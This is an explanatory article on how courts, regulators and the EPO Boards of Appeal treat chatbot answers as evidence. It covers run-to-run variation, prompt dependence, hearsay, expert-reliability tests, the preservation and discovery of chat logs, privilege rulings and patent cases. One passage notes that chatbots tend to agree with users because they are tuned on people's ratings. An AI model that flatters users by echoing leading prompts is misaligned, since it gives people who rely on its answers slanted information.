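# Chatbot Statements as Evidence: How Courts, Regulators and Investigators Have Treated Them

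## What a chatbot statement is and how evidence law works

A chatbot statement is text that a chatbot produced in reply to someone and that a person later relies on to prove something. One example surfaced in Texas in 2026, in litigation over a 2020 explosion that killed three people at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston. Plaintiffs accused the manufacturer 3M of servicing the factory's gas detectors badly. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) reported that 3M's expert witness asked ChatGPT to "show how 3M is 0% at fault" and then used it to write significant portions of his report. The jury found 3M 30% responsible, according to the law firm Arnold & Itkin's press release, *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026).

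What a report like that is worth depends partly on how the words in it came about, and so on how a chatbot writes.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that calculates how a text is likely to continue. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it could add. The software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

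A setting called temperature controls the draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, odds of 4 to 1. At a temperature of 1, the software draws "yes" 80% of the time. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 16 to 1, and "yes" comes up about 94% of the time. Doubling the temperature instead reduces the odds to their square root, 2 to 1, and "yes" comes up about 67% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software should always take the most likely token.

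A word sampled early in an answer affects everything after it. If a model begins with "no", it will probably go on to give reasons for "no". *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), a philosophical paper, concludes that at any temperature above zero, a model can answer the same question inconsistently on different occasions, with nothing in the context to explain the difference.

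Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes a test in which its engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because a server handles users' requests in batches, whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they go, so a different order can give a different result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Such a difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens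 the model picks. When the engineers rewrote the software to keep the order of addition constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system ran more slowly.

Both birthplaces are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Two answers can differ in wording and agree in substance, so anyone comparing them has to check which kind of difference they show. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. Over three runs of the same software-testing task, the success rate stayed close to 96%, although the individual test cases could differ. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that short answers vary less because they involve fewer random draws. But even short answers can vary in substance. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York judge found that three computers running Microsoft Copilot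 returned three different totals for one investment, as the ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* recounts.

### What goes into the answer besides the question

The model calculates its answer from all the text it has been given, and the last question is often a small part of that text. For evidence purposes, the prompt is everything the user typed or attached before the answer, including earlier turns of the conversation. If a user spends ten turns describing a company as blameless, the model calculates its eleventh answer from those descriptions as well as from the latest question.

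Some of the input never appears on the user's screen. The company running the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about tone, forbidden subjects or the company's products. Many chatbots also search the web and add what they find to the input, so a change to a web page can change the answer. Companies also replace the underlying model from time to time while keeping the product's name. If someone repeats a question six months later, the model, instructions and search results may all have changed.

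Chatbots also tend to agree with the user, because developers tune them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Leading prompts, which suggest the answer the questioner wants, are therefore especially risky. The request to show 3M "0% at fault" is an extreme example.

Small changes of phrasing can have large effects on a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same, according to *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026). *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 45.48 percentage points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. This may not be true of every model and every question. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models 262 dilemmas about which of two things to deal with first, each in an original and a reworded version, and found no statistically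 reliable shift in how often the models put a living subject first. The rewording was meant to add no new hazards, conclusions or moral rules, so the result is reassuring about paraphrase but has little bearing on leading prompts.

### Prompt dependence and run-to-run variation

Run-to-run variation is the difference between a chatbot's answers when someone enters exactly the same prompt again. Prompt dependence is how much an answer changes when the wording, order or context of the question changes.

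Suppose a customer asks a heater manufacturer's support chatbot "Can I leave this heater on overnight?" in ten new conversations, and it answers yes twice and no eight times. This difference between answers to the same question is run-to-run variation. The customer then types "My landlord says I can leave this heater on overnight. That's right, isn't it?" in ten more new conversations, and the chatbot answers yes nine times. The increase from two to nine is prompt dependence. The customer has to ask each version repeatedly to tell the two effects apart, because a single no to the first and a single yes to the second could be due to either the wording or chance.

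*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compared exact repeats with altered prompts on two small, older models. At temperature zero, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs with exact repeats and 57% with altered prompts. For llama3.1-8b, the figures were 9% and 27%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text with either kind of prompt. These figures count different wordings and do not show how often the substance changed. Because outputs vary even when the prompt stays the same, a fair test of prompt dependence needs a baseline of exact repeats. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for comparing models' outputs, has one mode that sends the same prompt between three and twenty times and another that tries small changes to it.

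### Admissibility and weight

U.S. courts, which often leave the facts to a jury, handle evidence in two steps. They first decide whether an item can be considered at all, which is called admissibility, and then how much an admitted item should count, which is called weight. Under Rule 104 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides admissibility, and the parties may still present evidence about weight to the jury. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

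Lawyers dispute whether a given weakness makes evidence inadmissible or only reduces the weight a jury should give it. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had been treating the requirements for expert testimony as questions of weight, and a 2023 amendment was needed to correct them. The same dispute can arise over a chatbot's answer. The side offering the answer can concede that the prompt was leading and argue that the jury may take that into account, while the other side will reply that the jury should never see the answer.

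To authenticate an item under Rule 901, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. The heater customer could meet this low standard for a screenshot by testifying that they saw those words on the screen. This would establish that the chatbot produced the sentence, but not that the sentence is true. A party can also authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result", which is much harder when the system answers the same question in different ways.

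### Hearsay and party admissions

In US federal law, hearsay is a person's out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove the statement is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, with many exceptions, because the other side cannot cross-examine someone who is not in court.

For hearsay purposes, Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it. According to a Pace University blog post, courts generally treat machine output such as breathalyser readings and GPS data as outside the hearsay rule for this reason, though a chatbot's answer looks much more like a human claim than a reading does. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules also thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This is a little odd, since the lack of cross-examination is also what makes human hearsay suspect.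 On that reasoning, any check on the reliability of a chatbot's answer has to come from outside the hearsay rule. The rule applies in the ordinary way to what the user typed, such as "the heater caught fire at 2 a.m.", because that is a person's assertion.

A party admission is a statement by an opposing party, or by someone speaking for it, that may be used against that party and is not hearsay under Rule 801. It covers what the party itself said, what it adopted as true, what a person it authorised said on the subject, and what its agent or employee said within the scope of the job. The statement need not have been damaging when made. It is unsettled whether a company's chatbot fits any of these categories. The provisions on authorised speakers, agents and employees presuppose a human being, but the company chose to offer the chatbot to its customers.

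### The reliability test for experts

Ordinary witnesses testify to what they perceived, while experts may give opinions after a judge checks their method. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the reference manual that federal judges use, traces how this check developed. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. Courts across the country adopted that test, and New York still applies it.

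The Supreme Court changed the federal test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. General acceptance became one of five factors. The others are whether the technique has been or can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, whether standards control its use, and its known or potential error rate. Judges became gatekeepers who must themselves find the method reliable. Under the current Rule 702, the party offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case.

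When *Daubert* went back to the appeals court, the judges added that experts who formed their opinions for the lawsuit, without independent research behind them, had to "explain precisely how they went about reaching their conclusions". An expert who took a conclusion from a chatbot can produce the prompt and the answer, but that record does not explain how the model got from one to the other.

### Courts that weigh evidence freely

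In much of continental Europe, the judges who decide what evidence to consider usually also decide the facts, sometimes with lay members, and few formal rules limit what they may consider. German civil courts, for instance, weigh all the evidence freely and must give their reasons in the judgment. Arbitrators and many small-claims tribunals in English-speaking countries have similar freedom.

Before such a tribunal, objecting that a chatbot's answer is hearsay or fails *Daubert* usually won't keep it out. The weaknesses behind those objections are instead reasons to give the answer little weight, and the safeguard is that the tribunal gives written reasons, which an appeal court can examine. A US jury normally gives none, which is one argument for screening evidence before jurors hear it. Free evaluation also has limits, especially in criminal trials. *Principles to govern regulation of digital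 and machine evidence* observes that the EU's AI legislation, as proposed in 2021, reflected concern for the right to a fair trial, the rights of the defence and the presumption of innocence, even though many European countries have centralised, judge-led systems.

### Four uses of one sentence

Under either system, the tribunal needs to know what a party wants the chatbot statement to prove. Suppose the heater manufacturer's chatbot wrote, "This heater is safe to leave on overnight", and a house later burned down.

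The landlord, sued for supplying the heater, might offer the sentence as proof of an outside fact, namely that the heater was safe. Its value as evidence then depends on whether it is true and what reason there is to trust a chatbot on the point. Prompt dependence and run-to-run variation both weaken it, because a source that would have given the opposite answer to a slightly different question, or to the same one a minute later, is poor proof that the heater was safe. Draft Rule 707, a proposed federal rule that the drafting committee sent back for further study in May 2026, concerns this use.

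If an engineer hired by the landlord writes the same sentence in a report, it becomes expert opinion. The court then examines what the engineer measured and whether the conclusion would stand without the chat. The 3M report is an example of this kind of evidence.

The tenant might sue the manufacturer and offer the sentence as the company's own statement, arguing that it was false and that the company is responsible for it. The tenant would not be trying to prove the sentence true. The main issues would be whether the company is responsible for what its chatbot says and whether the tenant was entitled to rely on it. It hardly matters that other customers got a different answer, because the claim is about the answer this tenant received. The prompt can still matter a great deal if the tenant coaxed the chatbot into saying yes.

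A regulator might collect the sentence as a sample of product behaviour, to show that the chatbot gives dangerous advice. One answer proves that this can happen, but the regulator needs many runs and a range of realistic prompts to prove how often it happens and to whom. The regulator is trying to measure the same variation between answers that weakens the landlord's evidence.

A single sentence can serve more than one of these purposes in the same trial. If evidence is admissible for one purpose but not another, Rule 105 requires the judge, when a party asks, to restrict it to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly. A judge could let the tenant show what the manufacturer's chatbot wrote but tell the jurors not to treat it as evidence that the heater was safe.

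Some chat logs are used in court for what they reveal about the user. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which a chief executive had consulted ChatGPT on corporate strategy. The court treated the sessions as evidence that the company's stated reasons for firing a subsidiary's key executives were a pretext. The log served the same purpose as a diary or a string of emails would have, so it did not matter whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

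## Keeping and obtaining the record of the exchange

Without a record of the prompt, it is impossible to work out how far a chatbot's answer depended on it. In *Matter of Weber*, the New York case in which three computers gave three totals, the expert who had used Copilot could not recall the prompt. The European Patent Office has refused to consider chatbot answers read aloud without the questions that produced them.

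### What to keep

The most important item is the whole conversation, saved as text, because the model calculates each answer from everything before it. Attached files matter for the same reason. Some chatbots also add details from the user's earlier conversations or instructions the user has saved, so even a new chat may start with hidden input. The date, product name and model version help a later reader find out whether the system has changed.

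Music publishers are suing Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, for copyright infringement over song lyrics. Anthropic asked the publishers for every prompt they had entered, along with the account, any system prompt, the temperature setting, and the date and time, according to the Northern District of California's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). People who use a model through its developer interface can often write the system prompt and set the temperature themselves, and can record both, but users of the ordinary app usually cannot see either.

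The record should also include failed and discarded attempts. If a lawyer enters 200 prompts and keeps only the one that produced a damaging answer, a reader will assume that the chatbot gives this answer readily, when it did so once in 200 tries.

A party that expects a lawsuit also has a legal reason to keep its chats. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that lost electronic information because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, if the information cannot be restored or replaced. Entering the prompt again will rarely replace a lost answer, because the new answer may differ.

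### What a screenshot proves

A screenshot backed by testimony from the person who took it will usually satisfy Rule 901, as in the heater example. But the screenshot normally leaves out the earlier turns, attached files, settings, model version and any other attempts. Someone could crop out the instruction "Answer like a heater salesman", and the picture would be genuine but misleading. Screenshots are also easy to forge, because a web browser's built-in tools let a user change the text on a page before capturing it.

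Rule 106 partly remedies cropping. When one side introduces part of a statement, the other side can insist that the jury also see any other part it should in fairness consider at the same time, provided that part still exists.

The company running the chatbot may have its own copy of the conversation, which can fill in missing turns and expose a forgery. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person's written certificate can authenticate this record without a live witness if the system that generated it is accurate. For a log, this means that the system reproduces what the user and the chatbot wrote.

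Providers' logs have gaps and are hard to search. OpenAI (2025) told a federal court that it compresses conversations for long-term storage, after which only limited metadata, such as the date, remains searchable. To find every chat that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress and process billions of conversations. A litigant who wants a particular chat should therefore be ready to give the account and date.

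Deleted chats may be unrecoverable. The Southern District of New York's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025) concerns a request that OpenAI preserve all future output logs, which the company had opposed as a "carte blanche, preserve everything request". The court ordered this in May 2025 but later ended the requirement for most users, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI will stop saving most ChatGPT users’ deleted chats* (October 2025).

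### Chats written to prepare a case

Two legal protections may prevent an opponent from obtaining someone's chats. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation.

Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, claimed both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection for his exchanges with Claude. After learning that he was the target of an investigation, he had used Claude to write reports outlining a possible defence, and later shared them with his lawyers, who had not asked for them. FBI agents found about 31 documents recording these exchanges when they searched his home in November 2025. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the federal judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

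Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of privilege. Rakoff also found that the chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect users' inputs, train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Whether Heppner was seeking legal advice was a closer question. If his lawyers had told him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it might arguably have functioned like a professional who assists a lawyer and comes within the privilege. Since they had not, the issue was whether Heppner wanted legal advice from Claude itself. On this point Rakoff cited Claude's answer when prosecutors asked whether it could give legal advice, which was that it was not a lawyer. This was a single answer to a question from one side, but the ruling did not depend on it.

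Rakoff rejected the work-product claim because, in his view, the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. Heppner had acted on his own, and his lawyer conceded that the documents later affected the defence strategy but did not reflect it when Heppner wrote them.

Rakoff announced the ruling on 10 February 2026. On the same day, a federal court in Michigan reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, and a magistrate judge in Colorado sided with the Michigan court in March, according to the New York City Bar Association. The Michigan plaintiff was representing herself. Proskauer's *Michigan Federal Court Protects AI-Assisted Litigation Work Product* explains that the court held she could claim work-product protection for her own preparation and had not waived it by using ChatGPT.

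*Assini v. Hayward*, a business dispute in a New York state trial court, also involved a litigant without a lawyer. The plaintiffs subpoenaed OpenAI for the defendant John Recchio's case-related ChatGPT history, according to Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York*. They wanted all the prompts, uploads and outputs behind his filings and sworn statements, according to the National Law Review's *New York Court Recognizes Work-Product Protection for AI Prompts and Outputs* (2026). In June 2026, Justice Rhonda Fischer quashed the subpoena, holding that using an AI tool neither gives up confidentiality nor waives work-product protection, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery* (2026) discusses *Assini* alongside a Texas Business Court decision, issued a day earlier, that also protected a litigant's ChatGPT conversations.

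Differences in the facts explain much of the disagreement. New England Biz Law Update's *Are AI prompts privileged?* (2026) points to whether the case was civil or criminal and to who was using the AI. People who represent themselves do the work a lawyer would do, so protecting their notes fits even Rakoff's account of the doctrine. The civil and criminal rules also differ. The federal civil rule covers documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", which on its face includes a party's own notes. Heppner relied on a criminal rule that protects a defendant's documents from pretrial discovery, but the FBI had obtained his with a search warrant, so Rakoff found that the rule did not apply.

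Sharing a privileged communication with an outsider generally destroys the privilege, but work product usually loses its protection only if the disclosure makes it likely that the opponent will obtain it. A privacy policy like Anthropic's is therefore a bigger problem for someone claiming privilege than for someone claiming work-product protection.

These differences do not fully reconcile the rulings. Rakoff expressly disagreed with *Shih v. Petal Card*, an earlier civil decision that had protected a party's communications without proof that a lawyer had directed the work. Under Rakoff's reasoning, someone who has a lawyer but consults a chatbot independently could lose in a civil case too. Another court has since moved in this direction. In *Shealy v. Seaside*, decided in June 2026, the court refused to protect material that the plaintiff's romantic partner had asked an AI system to produce.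 The court also indicated, without deciding, that documents a party generates without a lawyer's direction may be unprotected (Costello and Tierney, 2026, *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside*). *Heppner* and *Assini* are both trial-level decisions, which other courts are free to reject.

Even the more protective rulings cover only preparation for litigation. If the tenant in the heater example asked a chatbot about the heater before the fire, neither protection would normally apply. A chat after the fire about how to sue the manufacturer might be protected, depending on the court and on whether a lawyer had asked for it.

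### Test prompts that lawyers leave out

Lawyers also use chatbots to gather evidence against the companies that make them. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, authors including Paul Tremblay and Sarah Silverman attached ChatGPT's summaries of their books to their complaint as evidence that OpenAI had trained the model on those books. They agreed to hand over the prompts behind these summaries but not the tests that had failed to support their case. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Rejects AI Class Action Plaintiffs’ Cherry-Picking* (2024), OpenAI called the published results "cherry-picked" and asked for all the prompts and test results.

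Magistrate Judge Robert Illman agreed with OpenAI in June 2024. According to *Uncharted Waters* (Zolner and Farrior, 2025), he regarded the failed tests and account settings as mostly factual material, which has weaker protection than a lawyer's opinions. He also found that the authors suing OpenAI had given up protection for the failed tests by relying on the successful ones. He rejected the suggestion that OpenAI could run its own tests, because nobody can replicate a test without the exact prompts and settings.

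In August 2024, District Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín overturned the order. The lawyers had written the prompts, so the prompts contained their "mental impressions and opinions about how to interrogate ChatGPT" (quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Motion for Relief in Prompts and Outputs Production Order Granted*, 2024). A court can order disclosure of such opinion work product only if the lawyer's thinking is itself at issue and the need is compelling, and OpenAI had shown neither.

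The ruling protects legal strategy, but it means the court sees the successful attempts without knowing how many others failed. The dispute came up again in *Concord*, where the publishers had handed over about 4,659 prompts and outputs they relied on. Anthropic argued that it needed the rest to rebut the claim that Claude readily reproduces lyrics, since the successes might have taken "hundreds of unsuccessful attempts". Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen followed *Tremblay* and found the request too broad, noting that the publishers had so far used the outputs only as examples of infringement. But she left Anthropic free to ask later for specific facts behind specific claims. If the publishers later use their tests to show how easily Claude reproduces lyrics, the number of attempts will be essential, and they could disclose it without revealing how they worded each prompt.

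Prompts get less protection when they form part of an expert's method. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, the plaintiff's expert said she had used AI only to narrow the set of documents she needed to review. The federal court in Connecticut ordered disclosure of all her prompts because selecting documents was part of her method, according to Blakes' *Prompts and Production* (2026). That decision was under challenge in June 2026. A proposed rule in Ontario would go further, requiring any party that offers AI evidence to say so and allowing the court to demand the inputs.

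### Orders for millions of users' logs

When a litigant asks a provider for ordinary users' conversations in bulk, the court weighs their relevance against the burden of producing them and the loss of users' privacy. The conversations are not work product, because nobody wrote them to prepare a case.

News organisations and authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted ChatGPT logs as a sample of how the chatbot behaved. According to Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025), the publishers hoped to measure how often ChatGPT copied their reporting or substituted for it, and originally asked for 1.4 billion logs. The National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) recounts that they later asked for 120 million and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million.

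In October 2025 OpenAI proposed to search the sample of 20 million conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Its brief cited the plaintiffs' estimate that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the sample. Under the proposal, the parties could study the rest through metadata, such as labels from automatic classifiers. OpenAI argued that a chat about someone's finances or immigration status is still private after names are removed. It also complained that the court had refused to make The New York Times hand over its own chatbot logs.

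Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court reasoned that conversations that did not reproduce the plaintiffs' works could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. It also found that the reduced number of logs, the removal of identifying details and an order restricting how the parties could use the material gave users enough protection, and that no authority required it to choose the least burdensome method. The ruling also has the practical advantage of letting the plaintiffs check the conversations themselves rather than trust OpenAI's searches and labels.

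Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and excludes temporary, deleted and enterprise chats, so it may be a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves at work. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the newspapers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and of misrepresenting its ability to search its logs. AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false".

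Samples have to be this large because the relevant behaviour is rare. In *Concord*, the parties expected about 6 in every 100,000 exchanges to be relevant. The standard formula for the sample size is n = z²(1 − p) / (e²p), where p is the expected share of relevant exchanges, e is the margin of error as a fraction of that share, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Anthropic proposed a margin of 25%, which requires about 1 million exchanges, while the publishers wanted 5%, which requires about 25.6 million. Van Keulen chose roughly 11.3% and ordered 5 million, which should contain about 300 relevant exchanges, give or take 34.

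The *Concord* sample consists of single prompts with their answers, whereas OpenAI had to produce whole conversations. Single exchanges reveal less about users, but without the earlier turns an analyst cannot tell whether a user had steered the chatbot towards its answer.

### A log as evidence of intent

According to Blakes, chatbot logs in the Delaware case *Fortis Advisors v. Krafton* showed that Krafton's chief executive had used AI to devise a plan to take control of a subsidiary and avoid an earnout. An earnout is an extra payment a buyer owes if the business it bought meets agreed targets. Krafton then carried out the plan, and the court treated the logs as evidence of its intent and bad faith.

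In a log like this, the prompts are the executive's own words and can count as a party admission by the company. The replies give those words context and show what the executive had read before acting. If the chatbot had written that the contract allowed the takeover, that reply could help show what the executive believed, but using it to prove what the contract allowed would mean relying on the chatbot for a legal opinion.

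A chatbot's reply can be good evidence of what its reader knew, even if the reply is false. In *Cork v. Smith*, an English case that Blakes also describes, a law firm sent the High Court a letter relying on a statutory provision that did not exist as quoted. The firm produced the lawyer's chat transcripts, which showed that the chatbot had invented the wording but had also warned the lawyer to "verify the wording". The court relied on the transcripts to find that the lawyer had been careless. A screenshot of only the invented provision would have omitted the warning and made it look as if the chatbot had simply misled the lawyer.

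### Checklist for a usable record

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation as text, plus screenshots of the key passages | Earlier turns affect later answers, and the two copies can corroborate each other |
| Attached files and copies of any web pages the chatbot cited | They may have been part of the input, and web pages change |
| Account, date, time and time zone | The provider needs them to find its own copy |
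| Product name and model version | The model can change while the name stays the same |
| Settings, saved instructions and any system prompt the user wrote | A fair repeat of the test needs the same conditions |
| Every attempt, including failed and discarded ones | One striking answer means little without the number of tries |
| Who typed the prompts, why, and whether a lawyer asked for them | Someone may have to testify to the record, and legal protection can depend on the purpose |
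| An untouched original file and its hash, a short code calculated from the contents | If anyone edits the file, the code will no longer match |

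## Offering a chatbot's answer as proof of a fact

A full record of a chat can establish what the user asked and what the chatbot wrote. Someone who wants to use the answer to prove a fact beyond the chat itself must also give the tribunal a reason to believe it. In at least three cases, parties have tried to use a chatbot's answer as proof before the Boards of Appeal of the European Patent Office (EPO), which review the office's patent decisions.

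Two of those cases depended on how a "person skilled in the art" would read a patent. *An LLM is not (yet) a person skilled in the art* (Hughes, 2025) explains that this person is an imaginary practitioner of average ability who has the general knowledge of a technical field. That knowledge stops at a set date, usually the day the inventor first applied for a patent. Companies can win or lose a patent depending on how this person would have understood a single word.

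### ChatGPT on the meaning of "check"

In the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 1193/23* (2025), Rieter defended a patent against a challenge from another company, Saurer. The patent covered a method for safely starting and stopping a yarn-spinning machine's rotors, which are held in position by magnetic bearings. The method involved checking (*überprüfen* in the German text) the bearings' position control (*Lageregelung*) or the data connection to the motor's controls. If the check failed, the machine would stop the rotor or prevent it from starting.

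A patent claim is not new if a single earlier document discloses everything in it. Saurer pointed to an earlier patent for a machine that monitored the gap in its magnetic bearings and switched off the drive when the gap passed a limit. Saurer argued that this was already a check of the position control (*Lageregelung*). Rieter replied that *Lageregelung* meant a device, so checking it meant testing whether the device worked. It also argued that *überprüfen* meant checking once, unlike *überwachen*, which meant monitoring continuously. At the hearing on 15 April 2025, Rieter read ChatGPT's answers to the board and said they confirmed both points.

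The board declined to consider the exact content of the answers because Rieter had not filed them in writing, even after the board pointed this out. The answers were long, and Rieter had presented some of them only as bullet points. Saurer could hardly have tested a long answer that it had only heard. Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person* adds that Rieter had not filed its questions or their context either. That was also a gap, but the board's stated objection concerned only the missing answers.

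A complete transcript would have met this objection, but the board also considered ChatGPT's answer irrelevant in itself, because the issue was what the skilled person would understand. It said the growing use of chatbots did not justify assuming that an answer correctly reflected this understanding, because users do not know what data the model learned from and its answer can depend sensitively on the context and exact wording of the question. The answer would also have to match how specialists in the field used the words at the relevant time. Rieter could have proved that usage with technical literature, for example, but had filed none.

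The board then interpreted the claim for itself, reading the disputed words more broadly than Rieter wanted, and found that the earlier patent already disclosed everything in the claim. It also rejected Rieter's five fallback versions and revoked the patent (IPPT, *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person*, 2025). ChatGPT may well have been right that German speakers usually distinguish *überprüfen* from *überwachen*, but that would not have settled whether an engineer would read this claim as excluding continuous monitoring.

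Hogan Lovells described this as the first time the boards had dealt with AI in an argument about what a claim means. But the board cited an earlier decision, T 206/22, in which a party had also used ChatGPT to interpret a claim. According to the patent firm GJE, the board in that earlier case dismissed ChatGPT's answer because a chatbot is not equivalent to the skilled person, who is a specialist in a well-defined field. Lavigne and Loubet, in *ChatGPT is not a skilled person*, report a further argument that the skilled person knows what was available when the inventor applied for the patent, while a chatbot may draw on information that appeared later.

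Suppose a patent filed in 2015 mentions a "transformer". An engineer reading it then would have thought of a device that changes voltage. A chatbot today was trained on years of writing about the transformer, an AI design that researchers introduced in 2017. If asked what the word means, it could describe current usage correctly and still be wrong about the patent.

### Copilot on the safety of a chip

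In the third case, the EPO Boards of Appeal's *T 0535/21* (2024), SEW-Eurodrive wanted to patent an electrical converter controlled by a microcontroller, a small chip that combines a processor with memory and other components. An earlier device used a microprocessor instead. The company argued that the microcontroller and the converter's other new features worked together to make industrial equipment safer, which would have helped show that the invention was not obvious.

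Before the hearing, the board observed that SEW-Eurodrive had not explained in what sense a microcontroller made anything safer. The company responded with an extract from a conversation in which it had asked Microsoft Copilot whether a microcontroller is safer than a microprocessor or whether the two are equally safe. Copilot listed several advantages of microcontrollers, including better real-time performance and stricter standardisation. It said microprocessors were more versatile but also more complex, and so potentially more prone to safety problems.

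The prompt was mildly leading because it left out the possibility that the microprocessor is safer. It was also ambiguous, because the German word *Sicherheit* covers both safety, such as a motor stopping when it should, and security, such as resistance to hackers. GJE's English translation of the question uses one word in the first half and the other in the second. An answer that doesn't distinguish between the two is weak evidence about either.

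The board accepted that Copilot's statements might be correct but held that the extract was not suitable evidence for them. The extract carried a warning that AI-generated content could be wrong, which SEW-Eurodrive had itself pointed out. Someone would therefore have to verify the statements against independent sources. Copilot had listed some sources, but the board thought someone would also have to check whether they existed and, if so, whether they were good enough.

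The board did not pursue these questions, because the company's argument failed even if everything Copilot had written was true. SEW-Eurodrive had not defined what "safer" meant for this converter, and the features did not reinforce one another, since checking the data would prevent errors whichever chip the converter used. The remarks about Copilot therefore did not decide the case, but they are the most far-reaching of the boards' comments, because the relative safety of two kinds of chip is an ordinary technical fact. The EPO Boards of Appeal's *Abstracts of decisions* (2025) lists the case under the law of evidence and the spinning-machine case under the interpretation of claims.

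The warning label is the weakest of the board's reasons. A chatbot displays the same warning above right and wrong answers, so the label does not show whether a particular answer is right. The digest also carries a disclaimer against relying on its summaries in any way, but this does not make its summary of the Copilot case inaccurate. The digest refers readers to the full decisions, where they can check each sentence, whereas nobody had checked the answer that SEW-Eurodrive offered the board.

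### Better prompts and older models

GJE notes that the boards have not ruled out chatbot evidence altogether, and several patent lawyers have asked what would make it acceptable. Hughes considers the unknown training data the weakest objection, because the leading models are trained on vast amounts of text from books and the internet, which in most fields probably covers what the skilled person would know. Hogan Lovells disagrees and thinks this objection will be harder to meet than the one about prompt wording, because a party can at least disclose its prompts.

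Both points have merit. A model trained on the specialist literature has also been trained on a great deal of other text, and it is unclear which its answer reflects. Hughes accepts that without guidance about the technical field, a chatbot may define a specialised term too broadly. She proposes naming the field in the prompt, including the EPO's guidance on the skilled person and asking the model to answer as that person.

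Hughes asked Claude about a word from another dispute, G 1/24, about a patent for an electronic cigarette. The issue was whether "gathered" tobacco included tobacco wound into a spiral. Claude answered that it did not, and that the two words referred to different manufacturing techniques. Hughes thought this was a reasonably good technical definition, and it fits the referring board's finding that "gathered" had a specific meaning in the industry. She acknowledged that Claude might have picked up published commentary on the case.

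Another limitation of Hughes's published prompt is that it included the claim but not the patent's description, the longer text that explains the invention. The description defined "gathered" to include spiralled tobacco, which could have reversed the answer. Hughes is an expert and took care over the prompt, but she still left the description out. The legal question in G 1/24 was whether the description should affect the meaning of the claim. The EPO's Enlarged Board of Appeal, which settles disputed points of patent law, later ruled that readers must always consult the description.

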